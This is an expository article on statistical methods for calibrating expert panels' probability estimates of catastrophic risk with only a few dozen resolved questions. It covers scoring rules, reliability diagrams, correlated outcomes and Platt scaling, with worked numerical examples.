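# Calibrating expert probability estimates of catastrophic risk from small samples

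## What it means to calibrate a panel's probability of catastrophe

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities when there is too little historical data to estimate them from. Catastrophic risk researchers rely on it heavily because the events they study have happened rarely or never. Calibrating a panel of experts means comparing its stated probabilities with what happened on questions that have since been answered, then using the error to correct its probability for the catastrophe.

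In a typical case, thirty specialists answer one question, and their answers might range from 0.01% to 20%. Published estimates also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites both a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and an expert median of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. A decision-maker setting a budget needs a single probability that is not systematically too high or too low. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Taken literally, that is 300 expected deaths a year. The figure should be 100 if such specialists habitually overestimate the probability by a factor of three, and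 900 if they underestimate it by the same factor.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Dawid explains this with weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). We can group days by the forecast chance of rain, such as all the days with a forecast near 30%, and calculate the share of days in each group on which it rained. If we plot these shares against the forecasts and the points fall on the diagonal, the forecaster is calibrated.

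Calibration does not measure discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose that ten of forty questions turn out "yes". Anna says 25% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows the base rate, the overall share of such events that happen. Ben says 5% on twenty questions, one of which turns out "yes", and 45% on the other twenty, nine of which do. He is as well calibrated as Anna, and his forecasts also show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". Clara says 90% on each of the ten questions that turn out "yes" and 80% on each of the thirty that turn out "no". She discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the events she gave an 80% chance happened.

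Clara is much easier to help than Anna. A rule that turned 80% into 0% and 90% into 100% would make Clara's forecasts perfect on these forty questions, though probably not on the next forty. No such rule helps Anna, because she gave only one number and any rule would just replace it with another. A recalibration map is a function that turns a stated probability into a corrected one. Dawid cites a 1958 paper by Cox for the suggestion that if rain follows only 20% of a forecaster's "30%" forecasts, the listener should treat "30%" as 20%. Such a map corrects the numbers but adds no knowledge of which events will happen.

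The distinction between discrimination and calibration has practical consequences in medicine. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well. On the usual measure, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the disease got a higher score than one who did not, QRISK2 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20% or more, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206. A ranking of patients would not have revealed the overestimation. This problem is more serious for a catastrophe panel, because its client usually wants to know the size of one risk and has nothing to rank.

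### Scores and log odds

The Brier score and the log score are two common ways to grade probabilities once the outcomes are known. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% for an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The log score is infinite if the forecast gave zero probability to what happened.

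| Forecaster | Calibrated | Discriminates | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always 25%) | yes | no | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Ben (5% or 45%) | yes | partly | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Clara (80% or 90%) | no | perfectly | 0.48 | 1.23 |

Both scores measure discrimination as well as calibration. Ben scores better than Anna although they are equally well calibrated, so a better score alone is not evidence of better calibration.

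Catastrophe forecasts cluster near zero, where a large difference in risk can be only a small difference in percentage points. A drop from 1% to 0.1% cuts the risk tenfold, but it is 0.9 percentage points, the same as a drop from 50.9% to 50%. Analysts therefore often work in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50%, −4.60 for 1% and −6.91 for 0.1%. On this scale, the drop from 1% to 0.1% is 2.31 units, while the drop from 50.9% to 50% is only 0.04.

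The choice of score also matters for small probabilities. Suppose an event happens once in a hundred times and a forecaster always gives it 0.1%. Her expected Brier score is 0.00998, against 0.00990 for someone who says 1%, so a tenfold error makes the score less than one percent worse. Her expected log score is 0.070, against 0.056, which is a quarter worse. The log score is therefore far more sensitive to errors among small probabilities, but it is also less stable, because a single surprise can outweigh everything else in a short list of questions.

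### The number of experts and the number of outcomes

Analysts use seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, to test experts or correct their estimates. The target question is the one they want to answer, but its outcome is not available. For example, one target question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

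The same institute has put a seed and a target side by side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted the result of a randomized trial on whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help people carry out laboratory tasks. They also gave the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median forecast for the improvement in the trial was 27%, and the actual figure was 5%. After seeing this, most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of an outbreak. (The seed here was a quantity, where most of the methods in later sections need events that happen or don't.)

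A bigger panel would probably not have done much better. Three hundred respondents drawn from the same circles would have given a more precise median, but it would still have been near 27%, with no reason to move towards 5%. To learn more about the panel's error, the analyst needs more resolved questions, because adding experts only improves the estimate of the panel's opinion.

Adding experts to a panel soon stops helping much, because averaging reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each expert's answer, in log odds, is the answer a calibrated forecaster would give on the same evidence, plus an error that all the experts share and an error of the expert's own. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and the private errors 1.5, the error of a thirty-expert average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.5²/30) = 1.04. With three hundred experts it is 1.004. Only outcomes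 can reveal the shared error, and an error of one standard deviation is enough to multiply or divide the odds by 2.7.

Thirty experts answering forty questions give 1,200 judgments but only forty outcomes. If a quarter of the events happen, the standard error of that frequency is √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 7 percentage points, provided the questions are independent. Treating all 1,200 judgments as independent gives a standard error of 1.25 points, which is too small because the thirty judgments on each question share the same outcome. If that outcome depended on something no expert foresaw, all thirty judgments are wrong for the same reason.

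### Why the target cannot do the calibrating

Waiting to see who was right is not a practical way to calibrate forecasts of catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the standard cure for vague forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, but notes that this is unsatisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to check the forecast, and even when a catastrophe leaves survivors, the answer arrives too late for the decision it was meant to inform.

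If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the analyst learns very little. Suppose one expert gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, another gave 10%, and none occurs. They had assigned probabilities of 99.7% and 90% to that outcome, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by a ratio of 1.11 to 1, which would hardly change the mind of anyone who already had a view.

So the evidence about the panel has to come from the seed questions. The analyst asks the experts the seed questions and the target question, in the same form as far as possible, and combines their answers into one probability per question. The analyst then fits a recalibration map to the calibration set, which consists of the forecasts and outcomes for the seed questions, and applies the map to the combined answer on the target. Some analysts recalibrate each expert's answers before combining them. Either way, applying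 the map to the target assumes that the panel errs about the catastrophe in the same way it errs about the seed questions, and the analyst cannot use the target question to check this assumption.

Dawid's paper suggests why experts may be unable to correct their own probabilities. A forecaster is coherent if all his probabilities together obey the laws of probability. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose he states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the actual maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. His own probabilities imply that this is an unlikely accident, however long it continues. Dawid regards this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated and no realistic one would be so sure of himself. An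 analyst outside the panel doesn't have to share the forecaster's certainty and can treat the 80% as evidence that his medians are too low.

### What a calibrated probability of one event can mean

A panel's 2% probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is calibrated if it belongs to a class of judgments, made by the same panel in the same way and corrected by the same map, in which corrected judgments of 2% have come true about one time in fifty. The frequency is a property of the judgments, since the catastrophe either happens or does not and has no frequency of its own. Dawid's account does not require repeated trials under constant conditions, or a "true" probability of rain on a given day that the forecaster is trying to hit.

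*The calibration question* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 1984) argues that the long-run frequency criterion has no relevance to the probability of any event. It proposes treating calibration as a property of an assessor's entire body of opinion, and derives the result that every coherent body of opinion is then well calibrated. This result is not much use for correcting a panel, because an expert who says 0.01% and one who says 20% can both be coherent. The criticism of the frequency criterion is harder to dismiss, because the fact that one in fifty of a panel's other judgments came true is relevant to the catastrophe only for someone who thinks the catastrophe judgment resembles the others. *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, which considers a decision-maker with one expert and one event, similarly suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of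 the decision-maker.

The correction to a forecast depends on which past forecasts it is compared with. Suppose a panel gives 5% to a pandemic of a certain size. One in twenty of all its past 5% forecasts came true, which suggests leaving the number alone. One in ten of its 5% forecasts about disease came true, which suggests doubling it. None of its eight 5% forecasts about events without precedent came true, which suggests lowering it. The pandemic forecast belongs to all three classes, and the choice among them looks arbitrary. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes the traditional version, which obstructs the estimation of a single individual probability, from one that can arise when statistical tools make predictions about many individuals at once. A catastrophe panel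 faces the traditional version because it has one target.

Under Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on any class of forecasts, as long as nobody uses the outcomes to decide what goes into it. An analyst can therefore partly guard against a misleading choice of class by fixing the class before looking at the outcomes, which rules out picking one that gives a welcome answer, and by testing the panel on several classes. The extra tests can reveal errors that the full set of forecasts hides. In Dawid's example, a forecaster who treats successive events as independent, when each depends on the one before, looks well calibrated over the whole sequence but poorly calibrated on the events that follow an occurrence.

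This narrows the choice of class but does not settle it. Choosing is harder for a catastrophe than in the pandemic example, because the most natural class, forecasts of catastrophes on that scale, contains no resolved question in which the event occurred. Any class with a useful mixture of outcomes has to be based on some other similarity, such as the people answering, the subject, the time horizon or the size of the stated probability. The analyst has to justify relying on that similarity with something other than the forty outcomes.

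## How much a few dozen outcomes can show

A real panel can offer about forty resolved questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 participants. Some were specialists and the others were superforecasters, generalists selected for an accurate record on short-range questions. The outcomes of 38 questions were known when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, too little to rule out chance.

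### Reliability diagrams and measured calibration error

A reliability diagram, like the one Dawid described for rain, plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. If forty questions fall evenly into ten bins, each bin holds four, and a single outcome changes its bin's observed frequency by 25 percentage points. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 45% to each of four independent questions. The observed frequency in her bin can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. It equals 50% about 37% of the time, and otherwise it differs from her forecast by at least 20 points.

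Analysts often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of questions. In a small sample, it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains that forecasts and frequencies always differ somewhat in a finite sample, and that taking absolute values makes gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of canceling.

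With only forty questions, chance greatly inflates measured calibration error. If a calibrated forecaster answers forty independent questions, four at each of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, her measured error will average 16 percentage points. With 400 questions, forty at each level, it would still average about 5. So a panel with a measured error of 16 points on the forty-question set shows no sign of miscalibration.

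Using two bins of twenty would cut the average to about 7 points, but wide bins can hide errors. A panel whose 10% forecasts are too high and whose 40% forecasts are too low may look well calibrated when those questions share a bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studies the problem by assuming a true calibration curve, so that the real error is known, and varying the sample size and the number of bins. According to the paper, using too many bins gives a poor estimate of the curve when there are few samples.

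Statistical corrections help only partly. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* subtracts an estimate of the inflation, but in the example above the measured error would still have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points across sets of forty questions. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a recalibration map to some of the data and estimates the error from how much the map improves the forecasts on the rest. A badly fitted map can only make this estimate too low, but holding back data leaves fewer than forty questions for fitting the map.

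Clinical statisticians ask for far more than a few dozen outcomes before they draw a calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If a quarter of seed events happen, it would take 800 questions to get 200 events. For small datasets, they consider it defensible to estimate only an intercept, which shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, and a slope, which shows whether they are too extreme or too moderate. They advise against the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, partly because it has little power to detect miscalibration and doesn't show what kind there is, or how much.

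### How many judgments a comparison needs

Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that analysts cannot measure expertise reliably enough to justify weighting some experts more than others. They estimate that ten seed questions are too few to determine whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments, as Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*.

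Williams and colleagues don't give the significance level or statistical power behind the second figure, which depends heavily on both and on what is compared. For a simpler case, suppose that events a forecaster gives a 50% chance happen 60% of the time. An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level needs about 190 questions, all with a forecast of 50%. To distinguish this forecaster from a calibrated one when they answer different questions, the analyst needs about 390 questions from each. Even the first test needs nearly five times as many outcomes as a forty-question panel has. Thirty experts could supply 1,546 judgments by answering 52 questions each, but those judgments would cover only 52 outcomes.

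Repetition can partly make up for small samples. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analysed a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament in which they formed a group from the previous year's best performers. In 2013–14 this group beat the others, but the lead was not statistically significant. The same thing happened in the other years with such a group, and the repeated result is better evidence than any single year's result. Cooke (2015), in a reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, points to extensive public data on experts' performance. Such pooled records can show whether experts in general tend to err in some direction, but they are less informative about a particular panel.

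### When nothing happens

Most seed questions that resemble a catastrophe will resolve "no". Suppose forty independent events each had the same probability p, and none happened. The chance of that is (1 − p)^40, which stays above 5% as long as p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. At 95% confidence, then, the outcomes cannot rule out any rate up to 7.2%, whether a panel gave every event 0.1% or 5%.

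The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n questions without an event. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Questions, none with an event | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between its two ends, so its upper limit is higher, at 8.8% for forty questions.

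If each question has a 0.1% probability of an event, an analyst needs a thousand questions to expect one event, and even then there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Rae and Alexander observe in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017) that expert judgment is both most necessary and most questionable for rare major accidents.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that evaluating forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of those outcomes. An analyst short of events will therefore get misleading scores by choosing only seed questions about disasters that happened. On ten such questions, someone who gives every disaster 90% will beat a calibrated forecaster who gave each of them 5%, and the analyst will never see the first forecaster's false alarms.

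### Scores barely separate small probabilities

The Brier and log scores are both proper, so no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. But the advantage of the true probability can be tiny. In the earlier example, where an event's true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000081 and the expected log score by about 0.014 per question.

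Over a few dozen questions, chance can easily outweigh differences in forecasters' accuracy. For example, two forecasters might answer forty independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 1%. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. There is a 67% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets better Brier and log scores despite being wrong by a factor of ten. If even one event happens, the first forecaster does better on both. The analyst would need about 2,000 questions with the Brier score, or 1,100 with the log score, for the expected gap between the forecasters to reach two standard errors.

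Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, study the same problem in seismology. They use a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy shortly before one struck there. They compare two forecasts by calculating a confidence interval for the difference in scores, and state no preference if the interval includes zero. With 10,000 forecasts, they would prefer 0.1% to 0.033% only after more than 12 events, and the reverse only after fewer than two. The chance of more than 12 events is about 20% if 0.1% is correct, and the chance of fewer than two is about 15% if 0.033% is correct. At probabilities this small, 10,000 outcomes are therefore usually too few to show which of two forecasts is better when they differ by a factor of three.

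The Brier score has a further weakness for rare events. It depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true value, as Serafini and colleagues point out. If the true probability is 0.1%, for example, a forecast of zero beats one of 0.21%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that analysts should not use it to calibrate forecasts, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. Serafini and colleagues are more permissive and would choose the score according to how harmful overconfidence would be. For a catastrophe it would be very harmful, which favours the log score.

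Ranking forecasters against each other can also reward inaccurate forecasts. Serafini and colleagues prove that the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists have used to compare forecasts by dividing a pool of winnings among them, is improper when three or more forecasts compete. If most of the others overestimate the probability of a rare event, a forecast below the true probability can have a higher expected score than a forecast equal to it.

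In the existential risk tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to questions about low-probability events that did not occur. Someone who habitually understated small risks would also have scored well on those questions. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) finds a similar weakness in scores for forecasts of several quantities at once. Under realistic conditions, common proper scores failed to distinguish the true distribution from forecasts with significant flaws.

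### Questions that share a cause

All the figures so far assume that the outcomes are independent. If they share a cause, the panel's errors will tend to go in the same direction, and forty questions will provide less information than forty independent ones.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two questions, where the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. If every error has the same variance σ², the variance of the average over n questions is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent questions would give σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance:

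n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of n questions have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With forty questions and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 40/4.9, or about eight. The standard error of a 25% frequency then rises from 7 percentage points to 15. Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here. Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects helps much more. If forty questions form eight unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group, each group is equivalent to 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent questions, and the eight groups together to about 18.

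In the tournament, for example, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to the gold-level performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If the four outcomes were independent, these forecasts would put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. But faster AI progress than the forecasters expected would have made all four more likely. The outcomes are therefore strong evidence that the forecasters underestimated AI progress, but as evidence about their calibration in general, they are closer to one surprise than to four.

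An absence of events can mislead in the same way. Suppose forty questions ask about different consequences of a war that did not break out, and none could have happened without it. The analyst has observed only one outcome, so the 95% upper limit on the probability of war is 95%, not the 7.2% that forty independent outcomes would give. Forty outcomes are also too few to estimate ρ with much precision, so the analyst has to judge from the content of the questions which of them share a cause. The same difficulty affects the seed questions in Cooke's method of weighting experts.

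### Gross errors still show

Small samples can still expose large mistakes. Suppose a panel gives 1% to each of forty independent events and five of them happen. If the panel is calibrated, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 20,000. The chance of two or more is 6%, which would be unremarkable, but the chance of three or more is only 0.75%.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that picks out such errors, the calibrated size ratio. It is how many times larger a calibrated dataset would have to be for the observed mistakes to be expected by chance. A 1% forecast is 99% confidence in "no", so each of the five events counts as a mistake that a calibrated panel would make once in a hundred questions. A calibrated panel would make five such mistakes in 500 questions on average. This panel made five in forty, so its ratio is 12.5. The panel's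 expected calibration error is 11.5 percentage points, less than the 16 that chance alone produced in the ten-bin example.

The ratio is sound with forty questions, but its significance test is not. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use a normal approximation, which would put the chance of a ratio this high at less than one in a trillion, while the exact binomial probability is 1 in 20,000. In their own simulations with 100 predictions from calibrated models, the ratio exceeded the three-standard-deviation threshold in 0.70% of trials, compared with the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution. Shared causes weaken the evidence further. If a single cause with a probability of 1% would have produced all five events, the chance of seeing them is about 1 in 100.

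How easily a small sample reveals an error depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to doubt the panel if three or more of its forty 1% events happen. This test has a 78% chance of detecting the error if such events actually happen 10% of the time, but only a 12% chance if they happen 3% of the time. If they happen 0.1% of the time, no result can reveal the error, because even a calibrated panel would probably see no events. Overestimation is easier to detect at higher probabilities. If a panel is calibrated, there is only a 1.5% chance that none of forty events it rated at 10% will happen. Seed questions in this range can therefore show whether a panel exaggerates. But to use them to correct a forecast of 0.3%, the analyst has to assume how the panel's errors at 10% relate to its errors at 0.3%.

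## Platt scaling: recalibration with one or two parameters

Platt scaling relates a panel's errors at 10% to its errors at 0.3% by assuming a straight line in log odds. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the recalibration map is

logit(q) = a + b·logit(p)

where logit(p) is the log odds of p. The analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b from the calibration set. These two numbers then determine the correction for every forecast, including those far below any seed question.

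### What the intercept and the slope do

The map raises the stated odds to the power b and multiplies the result by e^a. With a = 0 and b = 1, it changes nothing. When b = 1, setting a < 0 lowers every forecast, which suits a panel that consistently overestimates, and setting a > 0 raises every forecast. When a = 0, a value of b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which suits a panel whose forecasts are too extreme. A value above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 100%, which suits a panel whose forecasts are too close to 50%.

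Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" both for forecasts that are too extreme and for consistent overestimation. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reserves it for the first error and treats the second as a bias towards calling things true. The distinction matters for a catastrophe panel because correcting the two errors can move a small forecast in opposite directions. With a = −1 and b = 0.8, a forecast of 10% falls to 6%, but one of 0.1% rises to 0.15%. The map leaves a forecast unchanged where its log odds equal a/(1 − b), here −5, or about 0.7%. So a panel that exaggerated the risks in its seed questions may still need its catastrophe forecast raised.

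Fixing one of the parameters gives a simpler map, and each version exactly corrects a particular kind of error. The intercept-only version (b = 1) suits someone who has seen all the disasters but only some of the uneventful cases. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, study statistical models trained on such data. If the training data include only a fraction π₀ of the non-events, an otherwise perfect model needs the correction a = ln π₀ with b = 1. By the same reasoning, an expert who has read about every laboratory accident but only one in ten of the uneventful years would say 10% when the right figure was 1.1%.

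The slope-only version (a = 0) suits someone who counts the same evidence several times. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, give the example of a classifier that receives k copies of one piece of information and treats them as independent. This multiplies its log odds by k, which a slope of 1/k corrects. An expert who starts from even odds and hears the same report from two colleagues could count it twice and say 6% instead of 20%. If she started from a base rate other than 50%, she would also need an intercept.

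Several fields developed this map independently. The statistician David Cox proposed it in 1958, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most prominent recalibration method for medical risk models. Psychologists know it as the "linear in log odds" function. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) writes it as q = δp^γ/(δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), which is the same formula with γ = b and δ = e^a. Karmarkar's 1978 equation is the slope-only version. John Platt's version, published around 2000, turned the scores of support vector machines, a type of classifier, into probabilities.

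### Why the line belongs on the log-odds scale

Platt's original formula, q = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), uses a raw classifier score f where the map above uses log odds. This was reasonable for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number. But some analysts have put probabilities straight into the formula, which gives logit(q) = a + b·p. No choice of a and b makes q equal to p everywhere, so the method distorts perfectly calibrated forecasts. Kull and colleagues give an example in which a classifier's probabilities were already quite good, and the correction worsened both its Brier score and its log score.

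The raw-probability version distorts small probabilities most. On the twelve questions introduced below, it turns a stated 0.1% into 9.7%, and even a stated zero comes out at about 9.7%. The log-odds version has no such floor and can leave good forecasts unchanged. Phelps and colleagues cite a simulation study in which this transformation generally improved calibration.

Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so analysts usually replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. The choice of replacement matters when the probability being estimated is itself near 0.1%, because an expert's "zero" might mean anything below that.

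### Fitting the map to twelve questions

The following twelve forecasts, already combined across a panel, will serve as an example in several sections.

| Forecast (%) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened? | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Maximum likelihood picks the a and b under which these outcomes would have been most probable. With yᵢ for the outcome of question i (1 or 0), the quantity to maximize is the log likelihood

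ℓ(a, b) = Σ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

This is the same as minimizing the log score of the corrected forecasts. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that this minimization problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum.

At the maximum, the corrected forecasts add up to the number of events that happened. The panel's forecasts add up to 3.63, but five events happened, so the fitted map has to raise the total. The table gives the result for all three versions of the map.

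| Version | a | b | 3% becomes | 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parameters | 0.91 | 1.06 | 5.8% | 0.16% |
| Intercept only | 0.84 | 1 (fixed) | 6.7% | 0.23% |
| Slope only | 0 (fixed) | 0.77 | 6.4% | 0.49% |

The three versions give nearly the same result for the 3% forecast, which lies within the range of the seed questions, but their results for the 0.1% forecast differ by a factor of three. The outcomes aren't enough to determine which version is right, because they are only 1.6 times as probable under the intercept-only fit as under the slope-only fit.

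If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated panel giving these forecasts would see five or more events 23% of the time, so the observed results don't show that a correction is needed.

The slope, b, is especially uncertain. With both parameters free, its standard error is about 0.6, so the data are compatible with stated probabilities that are much too extreme or much too close to 50%. The corrected probability becomes more uncertain as the stated probability moves farther from those given on the seed questions. For a stated 0.1%, the usual approximate 95% interval for the corrected probability runs from about two in a million to 60%. With b fixed at 1, the interval is 0.05% to 1.0%, but most of this narrowing comes from assuming that the slope is known.

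A single outcome can also change the slope a lot. If the event with the 8% forecast had not happened, the two-parameter fit would have a slope of about 2.2 and would turn a forecast of 0.1% into less than one in a million. The intercept-only fit would turn it into 0.13%, compared with 0.23% for the actual outcomes. With a dozen questions, the intercept-only fit is therefore much safer, unless the analyst has outside evidence about the slope (a later section covers how to use such evidence).

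Han and Budescu's data show how unstable slopes become when they are fitted to even less data. They recalibrated economists' probability distributions for euro-area inflation with a slope-only map, fitting a separate slope to each of more than 10,000 forecasts, so each slope was based on one outcome. The median slope was 0.91, close to no correction, but the mean was 7.1 and about 15% of the slopes were above 10.

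### Softened targets

Maximum likelihood can fail to give a finite estimate on a small calibration set. If neither the 8% nor the 30% event had happened, no event forecast at 45% or below would have happened, and every event forecast at 60% or above would have. The likelihood would then keep increasing as the slope grew, and the map would approach a step that turned every forecast into 0 or 100%. If none of the events on a list happens, the intercept goes to minus infinity instead, and every corrected forecast goes to zero.

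Platt's protection against this is to replace the outcomes 1 and 0 in the likelihood with less extreme targets. With N₊ events and N₋ non-events, they are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for an event, and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2) for a non-event.

*Probability Calibration Trees* explains that the formulas follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. They are equivalent to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each group. Dawid derives the same fraction for a forecaster who starts with no idea how often an event occurs. After r occurrences in n trials, the probability of another is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Clara, for example, said 90% for every event and 80% for every non-event. With ten events and thirty non-events, the formulas change her 90% to 11/12, or 92%, and her 80% to 1/32, or 3%. Plain maximum likelihood would have given 100% and 0%.

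*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still presents the softened targets as an option, though Phelps and colleagues note that analysts often leave them out. There is good reason to be wary of them when probabilities are small. In the twelve-question example, the targets are 6/7 for events and 1/9 for non-events, so the fit treats each "no" as an 11% chance of the event. The result is a = 0.45 and b = 0.64, which turns 3% into 15% and raises the catastrophe forecast nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%. Nearly all of that nineteenfold increase comes from the softening.

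If none of the events in a list of forty questions occurs, every target is 1/42, and the best fit is a flat line that turns all forecasts, whether 0.1% or 20%, into 2.4%. Platt's targets suit classifiers with thousands of examples, where adding one imaginary case to each group hardly matters. With a few dozen outcomes and a risk near 0.1%, they keep the estimates finite by making the risk look much larger.

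### What is known about human error

The analyst can't take a slope from psychological research instead of estimating it from twelve outcomes, because people don't seem to distort probabilities in a consistent way. Han and Budescu's review finds that people tend to overestimate rare events, underestimate very likely ones, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, which calls for a slope above 1. But it also finds that most studies report overconfidence, which calls for a slope below 1.

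Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the contradiction can come from how researchers sort the data. They reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same judgments. People's estimates looked too moderate when averaged over events of a given objective probability, but too extreme when grouped by size and compared with how often the answers were right. Their model reproduces both patterns by adding random error to accurate private judgments.

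Suppose, for example, that an expert's private judgments are perfectly calibrated, and that their log odds vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. She reports each judgment plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, also in log odds. Events she privately judges 5% likely then get an average report of about 7%, because noise can raise a small probability more than it can lower it. Yet events she reports at 5% happen about 14% of the time. Moderate judgments are more common than extreme ones, so a report of 5% is more often a higher judgment that noise lowered than a lower one that noise raised.

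A recalibration map has to start from what the expert reports, so the second figure is the relevant one. Platt scaling would give her a slope of about 0.6, although she has no bias. If a panel of thirty experts shared her private judgment and differed only in their noise, averaging their log odds would remove most of the noise, and the right slope for the average would be about 0.98. An analyst should therefore not apply a slope measured on individuals to a combined forecast. Turner and colleagues used real forecasts to compare correcting before combining with correcting after, and the section on combining estimates discusses their results.

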